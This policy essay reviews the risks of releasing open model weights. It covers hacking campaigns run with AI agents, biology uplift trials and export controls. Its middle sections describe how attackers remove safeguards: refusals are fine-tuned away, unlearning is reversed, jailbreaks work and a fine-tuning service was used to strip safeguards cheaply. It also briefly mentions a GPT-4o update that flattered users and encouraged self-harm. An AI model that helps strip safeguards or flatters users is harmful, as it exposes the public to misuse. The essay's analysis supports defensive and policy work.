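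Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta and later co-founded a security company, makes a different case for wide access in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that defenders have used frontier models to repair flaws far faster than attackers have exploited new ones, and that governments should worry less about denying models to attackers than about getting the best ones to defenders quickly. But he means access to closed models as well, and he thinks open weights greatly help attackers, because someone who runs GLM-5.2 on eight chips in a warehouse leaves no record on the developer's computers. Hacking with a closed model does leave a record, which may later reveal the targets and methods.

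Saxe's point about records seems to be the strongest reason to think that publishing weights, as distinct from building capable models, favours attackers. Most criminals need to hide their work from an AI company, but defenders rarely do, except for some who need to protect confidential data.

### What real attacks show

Criminals and spies also use closed models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Operators whom the company links to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian government bodies or drone makers. In another case, suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic found no hacking operations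 that used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

These cases raise the baseline for marginal risk, since the attackers got a lot of help without open weights. They also support Saxe's argument. Anthropic could identify the victims, close the accounts and warn the authorities because the attackers were using its service. This protection is slow and incomplete, as one attacker used a stolen customer key for about three weeks. But if the same people had used their own copies of GLM-5.2, no AI company could have shut off their access.

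Known cases cannot show how often attackers use open-weight models, because nobody can count misuse on private computers the way an AI company can count the misuse it detects in its own service. Axios mentions that researchers at the security firm Dream found "open-source AI agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The phrase may refer only to the software that directs a model and connects it to tools, and such software can often work with a closed model too.

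Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued on 6 October 2026 that warnings about GLM-5.3 had been fairly tested and had not held up, since he saw little public evidence of new harm more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. He thought that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April, incidents would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine".

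Later that month, security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to call the month "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance suspended withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument, but says he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word for a long and expensive period of repairs. He still distinguishes technology companies having to work extra hard from public infrastructure failing. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would also have to get victims to visit the page.

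Lambert's original argument relied too much on a short period without visible disasters. Criminals need time to adapt a new model to their work, and victims may not discover a theft for months. But Black October does not prove he was wrong about open weights. Many disclosures came from people trying to get flaws repaired, and one would expect a surge of repairs if defenders were using AI well.

Anthropic's cases show that hacking with AI agents has spread. In November 2025 the company described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. It has since seen every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, use the same method. Anthropic thinks the main danger is that AI speeds up every stage of an attack, letting people reach more targets with fewer resources. It is less concerned that AI will write attack code in bulk.

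The operations that Anthropic disrupted involved Claude, a closed model, so they do not show how much open-weight models have helped attackers. The surge of disclosures in October followed the release of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, but also the release of Kimi K3 a month earlier and the spread of ready-made, publicly downloadable software for running hacking agents. To find out what open weights contributed to attacks, investigators would need to know which model each attacker used, which is often hard to discover, and what that attacker would have done without it, which they can only guess.

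If attacks become faster and cheaper, the harm will probably fall on the organisations slowest to fix their software. A bank that installs security updates within a day may gain more from AI than it loses, because its staff can use the same models to look for weaknesses. A small clinic with a part-time technician gains little from a model nobody there has time to run, but it still faces attackers who can now try thousands of targets cheaply. Released weights could therefore help the average defender while leaving such clinics worse off.

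### Why biology is different

Amodei chose biology as his example because nobody can patch the human immune system the way a programmer can fix a software flaw once and send the fix to every user. Even if a released model helped vaccine researchers as much as it helped an attacker, the attacker's work could take effect first.

Researchers measure the danger with uplift studies, which compare how well people perform with and without a model. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked small groups to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. In response, Anthropic added stricter safeguards before releasing the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as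 novices without them.

The effect was much smaller in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in summer 2025 with 153 people who had little relevant experience. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. The tasks drew on skills needed to produce a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.6.

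The contrast probably arises because laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, which people cannot learn quickly from written advice. This is reassuring about novices in 2025, but it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have those skills and might need help only with planning.

The uncertainty in the laboratory trial also matters more than it would for hacking. Suppose twenty groups attempt a biological attack over some period, and each has a 1% chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. If AI multiplied each group's chance by the ratio that Active Site estimated for a single task, the total would rise to about 25%. At the ends of the plausible range, it would be 14% or 41%. So a trial that finds no clear effect is compatible with AI making such attacks slightly rarer or more than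 twice as likely. Celia Ford writes in Transformer, a publication about AI, that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them.

Most of this evidence comes from closed models, but open-weight models have probably caught up with the ones Active Site's participants used. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released several months after the trial ended. The gap between open and closed models also looks narrower in science than in hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. However, both models found the test so easy that it might not show a real difference in their ability.

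CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. The model answered more of them than the American models, and in more detail, although it refused more than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. If most were, the marginal risk of releasing a model like GLM-5.2 would be greatest from people with laboratory training who cannot get the same answers from a closed model. Neither novice study tested such people.

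## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

No developer can yet make a model safe and be sure that it will stay safe on other people's computers. If one could, there would be much less reason to argue about releasing weights. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection once people can download it. Researchers have had more success keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, but they have mostly tried this on small models, and the method suits biology better than hacking.

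### Safeguards outside and inside the model

Developers of closed models rely heavily on safeguards outside the model, such as filters and checks on customers. They can also withdraw a faulty model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of GPT-4o. OpenAI updated it in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not similarly withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

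| Safeguard | Where it is | What happens after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | On the developer's computers | The user can leave them out |
| Identity checks and account monitoring | On the developer's computers | The developer sees nothing |
| Withdrawal or repair | In the developer's control of the service | Existing copies stay as they are |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | They stay until someone trains them away |
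| Missing knowledge | In the weights | It stays missing until someone supplies it |

A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, and a responsible company may well run them, but only safeguards built into the weights come with every copy.

Trained refusals are the weaker of the two safeguards in the weights, because a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen still contains whatever it learned about that pathogen. People have published thousands of models with their refusals trained away, so most users don't need the skill to remove them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a hospital that adapts a model for medical notes may weaken the model's safeguards without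 knowing.

### Training a model to resist changes

Some researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove. One method is to simulate attacks during training, so that the model keeps its safeguards when someone alters it. Another, called unlearning, is to try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model.

The inventors of these methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of hostile training examples, but other teams get much worse results when they attack the same methods. Casper and colleagues report that the best independently tested methods withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. This is very little protection, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Unlearning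 also seems to hide knowledge more than remove it, which would explain why the knowledge comes back so quickly.

Even measuring resistance to tampering is difficult, because studies have used different attacks and scores. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to fix this with a common set of tests, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models using nine kinds of tampering. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues still call the effectiveness of such safeguards against real attackers uncertain. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to increase the amount of training required.

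### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learned the dangerous material. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from unfiltered text, and the others from text with most of the material related to biological threats removed.

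A program searched every document for terms typical of that material, such as "pathogen". Under the strict filter, the researchers removed every document containing at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder filter used a second program to keep harmless documents that the first had flagged during the last phase of training, which cut the share discarded in that phase from about 9% to 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

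O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions on fairly harmless biology that stands in for knowledge about weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a harder format in which the model considered one answer at a time. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

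The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added only after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which a user might do without meaning harm, quickly broke the safeguards added after training but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

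This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive the release of weights, but 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle, since the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. The documents and questions for the biology test cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. This difficulty would stop many amateurs, but probably not a state laboratory with its own experts. The filtered models were also weaker than other models of their size, so the study does not show how well the method works on a leading model.

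OpenAI tried a milder version of this approach, with less effect. It filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount, probably because half of a large collection of biology papers still contains most of the same facts. Casper and colleagues say that the details of filtering may matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish how much they removed.

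Filtering also works better for knowledge than for behaviour. Removing abusive text from the training data does not reliably produce a model that resists abusive requests, perhaps because insulting someone takes no specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had no success planting false information. When they trained models on deliberately incorrect biology, the models' test scores often went up.

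### Removable modules

Filtering virology out of a model's training data withholds that knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but would have to pay for two training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, tested a cheaper method called GRAM.

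GRAM adds a small module to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the general weights, so most of the virology knowledge collects in the module. The developer can keep the module for approved laboratories and delete it from the published copy. Deletion is necessary because if the module were only switched off, anyone who downloaded the model could switch it back on.

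In the simplest experiment, the researchers trained small models on two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics, and gave four of the topics their own modules. They scored each model against an ordinary one trained on all the stories. A model scores 1 on a topic if it predicts the text as well as the ordinary model does, and 0.5 if it predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a few stories from the removed topics to see how much of the ability to predict them returned.

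| Method | Score on removed topics | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, with modules deleted | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering the training data | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores for removed topics look high because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other children's story. The important difference is in the last column, where unlearning had almost no lasting effect and GRAM did as well as filtering.

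GRAM also matched filtering in a more realistic test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. It needed one training run to produce five versions of the model, while filtering needed five. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, GRAM did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects compared with 0.85 (lower is better). This matters because no developer can label trillions of words perfectly, and a filter lets through whatever nobody has labelled.

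The evidence on GRAM's durability is thinner than for *Deep Ignorance*. In the realistic test, the attack used about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used some 600 times as many. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model. The effect grew with size when each model was compared with an ordinary model of the same size, but Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. Amodei nevertheless mentioned the work as promising in his July statement calling for mandatory testing, which Anthropic published.

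### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In OpenAI's pre-release tests of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability, then trained it further in biology and hacking.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The company also wanted to know whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

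To answer the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High. The altered model was slightly better than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and worse on the other three. It fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3. Extra training barely improved its hacking, and it could not break into any of the simulated networks without hints. On the second question, they found that another open-weight model already scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss on most biology tests.

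OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model stayed below the High capability threshold. Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk, because they had not trained the rival open-weight models for misuse in the same way. But they acknowledge that a more inventive attacker might have drawn more harmful capability from gpt-oss.

The assessment supports releasing gpt-oss because the model was too weak to be very dangerous, even though its refusals failed completely, so it would not support releasing a much stronger model with the same refusals. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High capability level.

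OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods but not to repeat the work, later explaining that the fine-tuning took so many resources. One reviewer, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations fulfilled, including one to improve the training data for the biology attack.

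The remaining urgent recommendation was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close the altered model came to reaching them. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but it says its conclusions stayed the same.

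Few developers had followed OpenAI's example by late 2025. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released between January and October of that year. Only the documents for gpt-oss reported tests of hostile fine-tuning. None of the documents mentioned training the model to resist tampering.

The idea has since gained support in China. Tse and colleagues' framework, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, treats worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before releasing weights. It also recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 left out the findings of its safety review, so readers can't tell whether that release met the framework's standard.

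### Where missing knowledge is not enough

A model can use facts it never learned if someone includes them in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a biology question, the models answered well. An additional safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

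O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That is reassuring if the danger lies in a single fact, but less so if the user needs help choosing among fifty papers and combining their findings. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model without expert knowledge would also be worse at searching, as human novices are, but they know of no direct test on large models.

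Hacking is harder to filter out. A programmer who wants to stop attackers from reading a customer database has to understand how they would get in, so a model that learns to find and repair security flaws also learns much of what an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive skill as an open question, and Roland and colleagues accept that some abilities may be too entangled for any method to separate. GRAM's cybersecurity module does not settle the question, because the researchers trained it on academic papers and measured how well the model predicted similar text, which is very different from breaking into a network.

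Safeguards that rely on a model lacking dangerous knowledge are therefore most promising in biology, where a successful attack could do the most harm and defenders are slowest to respond. They offer much less protection against AI-assisted hacking, which is already happening.

Closed models' safeguards also fail. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get around safeguards. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites researchers who used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, and argues that restricting downloads would not fix this weakness.

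That is a good reason to supervise fine-tuning services more closely, but closed models are still easier to protect than open ones, because a company that discovers such an attack can start screening the training data customers send or stop offering fine-tuning.

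## Whether restrictions can be enforced, and who gains power from them

Once a model's weights are released, users can remove its trained refusals, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from people has to control who gets the model or who gets the computers to build one. Critics predict that such restrictions will only delay the spread of a capability, because another developer will soon publish something similar. They also predict that restrictions will give a few companies or governments too much power. Events in June 2026 offer some evidence on both predictions.

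### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it did so late the same day. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the White House had flagged a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed its severity.

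The department lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

In the meantime, Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in two stages, which is why sources give different dates. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got the model on 13 June and that the company published the weights on 16 June, four days after the order.

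The release of a free rival within a week does not show that the order was pointless. Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 in four days, and the model was not a full replacement. Government testers rated its hacking ability about level with that of the best closed models from four months earlier. Results on other work were mixed. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 narrowly beat Fable 5 on a test of fine-tuning other models, by 34% to 31%. On a test of writing business documents, GLM-5.2 scored 1,266 and Fable 5 scored 1,587. If these are ordinary Elo ratings, as in chess, Fable 5 would win about 86% of direct comparisons.

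The order was also too short to test whether restriction only delays a capability, because it lasted 18 days and open models trail closed ones by several months. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is a better test. It gave defenders a head start of a little over four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The first prediction therefore looks right about restrictions on one company's closed models. A government that wants a longer delay has to slow down the companies that are catching up.

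The June order is stronger evidence about power. With one letter, one department cut off customers around the world, including Americans whom the order did not cover. Neither the US government nor Z.ai could have cut off a company running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. But restrictions don't always favour leading developers. This order hurt Anthropic and gave the government more power.

### Chips and rented computers

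The US government's main way of slowing Chinese developers is to limit their access to advanced chips. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) credits these controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. He also said it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

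Export controls explain only part of that gap, because American companies also spend far more. Cheung and Wang cite figures for 2025 that put AI spending by America's four biggest technology firms at $350 billion or more, and spending by comparable Chinese firms at under $40 billion.

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, though they would trail by years if computing power decided everything. The shortage of computing power more clearly limits how many customers a Chinese company can serve. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, demand overwhelmed its computers, Scientific American reported, but the company still planned to publish the weights so that others could host the model. Chip controls therefore give Chinese developers a reason to publish weights, which can work against the aim of those who support the controls to keep strong models from spreading.

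US chip policy has also been inconsistent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government.

Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

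The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives an early indication of what the rule might do. Unnamed sources told the paper that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost overseas access entirely. If each Moonshot model is three months behind the frontier when it comes out, doubling the time between releases from six months to a year would leave its best model fifteen months behind just before the next release, rather than nine.

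That would be a much longer delay than the June order could have caused. But it is a forecast from anonymous sources, and the rule was barely two weeks old in early December. Enforcement also depends on data centre operators knowing who their customers really are, which is hard if a Chinese company rents through a partner in another country.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer train a model on a stronger model's outputs without having its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude on an industrial scale. Amodei wants a crackdown, and in July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, floated sanctions, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Axios reports that critics say AI developers use distillation routinely and that Anthropic is in a poor position to complain after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

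A developer can close accounts that send suspicious requests, but a company copying a model can spread its requests over thousands of accounts and make them look like ordinary work. A government that wanted to impose sanctions would have to prove where the training data came from, and nobody can read that from the weights. Outsiders also can't tell how much a successful crackdown would achieve, because they don't have Moonshot's training records. If Kimi K3 learned most of its skill from American models, Moonshot would fall well behind without them, but if distillation only saved some time and money, little would change.

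Cutting off every foreign customer, as Anthropic briefly had to do in June, would make distillation harder. But it would also stop most foreigners from paying for the model, and a determined company could still distill it through an American partner.

### Downloads and hosting

Cheung and Wang wrote in August that the US government had no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule from January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted models whose weights were already public. The Commerce Department began rescinding the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

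Even if a new law made websites such as Hugging Face delete a model, people could copy it from each other or from websites abroad. GLM-5.2's files take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Courts might also strike down the law. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system in case they do.

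Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. Hosting looks like one of the better points, because governments can find and inspect the companies that run models for others. Few people own the hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.2, so most users pay a company to run it for them. Willison found nine companies offering it through a single marketplace the day after its release.

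Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring Chinese models to pass the same tests as American ones before anyone may offer them on the US market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control, and regulators could withdraw a model if they later found a flaw. China might not want to submit its models to an American agency, but the agency could download and test any model with published weights without anyone's help.

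Such a rule would mainly control law-abiding hosts and their customers. It might also stop an amateur criminal who can't set up a large model, but not a skilled one who rents bare servers or uses a host in another country. The rule is still only a proposal, and current American policy goes against it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House left open models out of its new AI framework, which relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

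### Banning Chinese models

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price, and in July some people in Washington wanted to ban Chinese open-weight models. Others suggested labeling models by country of origin. The administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

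Opponents of a ban argued that it would hurt Americans. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, noted that American start-ups and scientists regularly use open models, and argued for regulating "conduct, not code". Brookings compared a ban to the high US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices for American buyers, and warned that other countries might retaliate. A July article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gave good reasons for American companies to choose Chinese models: the models are cheaper, run on the customer's own hardware, and have proved useful in defending against cyberattacks.

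The Republican chairs of two House committees took a narrower approach in a report on 20 November. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were adopting Chinese models. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as replacements.

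In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether it could be enforced. The answer depends largely on the ban's purpose. A ban would not stop hackers, as Amodei pointed out in July. But a ban meant to keep Chinese software out of power stations would apply to companies that could lose contracts if they disobeyed. The chairs' recommendation is therefore much easier to enforce than a general ban.

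A narrow ban would still have to define a Chinese model. By March, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to figures that Cheung and Wang cite. A supplier might buy a customer-service program from an American firm without knowing that the firm had built it on a fine-tuned copy of Qwen. Labels would help honest suppliers, but a rule would also have to specify whether a model stops being Chinese after enough retraining.

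### Beijing's choice

The strongest open-weight models have come from China since 2025, so the Chinese government has more control than the US government over whether new ones are released. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China could stop its companies from publishing weights but has so far let them.

It has several reasons to do so. Cheung and Wang explain that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a published model, which reduces China's reliance on Nvidia's software. Banks, officials and the armed forces can run the model offline, so no foreign provider can cut them off. Publication also wins influence abroad. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt free Chinese models to accept the technical standards that come with them, and calls this "using technology to carry rules".

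President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July that the world should encourage open source, but he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster therefore thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because officials already monitor what people say online and the models have some political discipline trained into them. He thinks a growing cyber threat to China is a more plausible cause.

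Chinese scholars have proposed treating models differently according to how dangerous they are. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers should only have to register basic open-source models, but should get a security assessment before exporting frontier ones and generally keep private any that bear on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban publishing any model that could help someone synthesise components of chemical or biological weapons.

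On 16 October, the government published draft export controls that partly resemble these ideas. The table combines details from AsiaOne, the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), and *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

| Treatment in the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Banned from export | Large models trained on China's "core data", and AI agents for defence, key infrastructure or core government work |
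| Restricted | Models trained on "important data", whatever their size |
| Simplified licensing | Exports of open-source technology, and Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
| Not covered | Use through an API, website or app, and technology that is already public |

Companies had to start registering certain exports on the day the draft appeared, although the public could comment until 15 November. DeepSeek and MiniMax soon registered and obtained the right to release models openly, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing has made clear it can cut off the supply but is not doing so.

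The Chinese draft puts conditions on handing over a model but does not restrict hosted access, whereas the American order in June cut off hosted access. A Chinese company could comply by keeping its best weights private and selling hosted access to foreigners. Those customers would then depend on the company much as Anthropic's customers depended on Anthropic.

The draft also affects the claim that restriction only delays the spread of a capability. That claim holds as long as somebody keeps publishing strong models. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing them, people who wanted open weights would have to wait for developers further from the frontier, and the delay could become much longer. Such a rule would be easy to enforce because it would apply to a few known companies before any copies existed.

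### Prices and who can train the next model

The market for closed models is already concentrated. Three providers handle about 88% of US companies' use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). The article's author works for Reflection, an AI company, and so has a stake in the subject. The figure seems to leave out models that companies run on their own machines. If so, it overstates the three providers' share of all AI use.

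Open weights put pressure on prices. In June, almost all the companies hosting GLM-5.2 charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Claude Opus cost $5 and $25, and GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30. GLM-5.2 generates about 43,000 output tokens per task on one widely used index, which costs about 19 cents. Opus would have to finish the same task in fewer than 7,600 output tokens to match that cost.

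Open weights spread the use of a model much more widely than the ability to make one, so a start-up that builds its product on Kimi K3 still depends on Moonshot, or another rich developer, for a better model next year. That developer may stop publishing weights. Alibaba has withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max, and ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January, when engineers wanted to publish weights in full and managers cared more about API income.

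Dean Ball of OpenAI objects that open weights discourage companies from investing in frontier models and would end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. The largest American companies invested enormous sums in 2025 despite competition from DeepSeek and Qwen, so any such effect has not been strong enough to stop them. If Ball is right, supporters of a slower race might count the reduced investment as an argument for open weights.

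### Countries that rely on foreign models

Many governments are trying to reduce their dependence on American and Chinese companies by developing their own AI. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of such efforts, counts 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and developers have disclosed how they built 40 of them. They built 17 from scratch, adapted an existing open-weight model for 19, and did both for four, so 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on a model that somebody else chose to publish. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a recent model on Qwen.

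Depending on a copy of an open model is safer than renting a closed one. A hospital that used Fable 5 lost it overnight on 12 June, whereas one that runs its own copy of Qwen can keep using it even if China stops all future releases. The model would gradually fall behind, but the hospital's managers would have months or years to find another.

That reassurance is only partial, because countries can come to depend on more than the weights. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is giving models away so that its companies can sell the technology around them, as Huawei did with telephone networks. The European think tank CFG warns in *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* that uncritical use of Chinese models replaces one dependency with another.

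China's October draft made these worries more urgent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights, and its *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers the implications for countries that want control over their own AI. Jaipragas, writing from Singapore after the events of June and July, had already concluded in *Open or closed AI?* (2026) that either power might shut others out and that small countries should not rush to pick a side.

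Brookings (2026) recommends that countries prepare through "managed interdependence", with each country identifying the suppliers it relies on at every stage, from minerals to applications, then diversifying them and insisting on standards that make switching easier. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models to avoid leaving this market to China. Those models would give other countries a second source, though a later US administration could restrict it.

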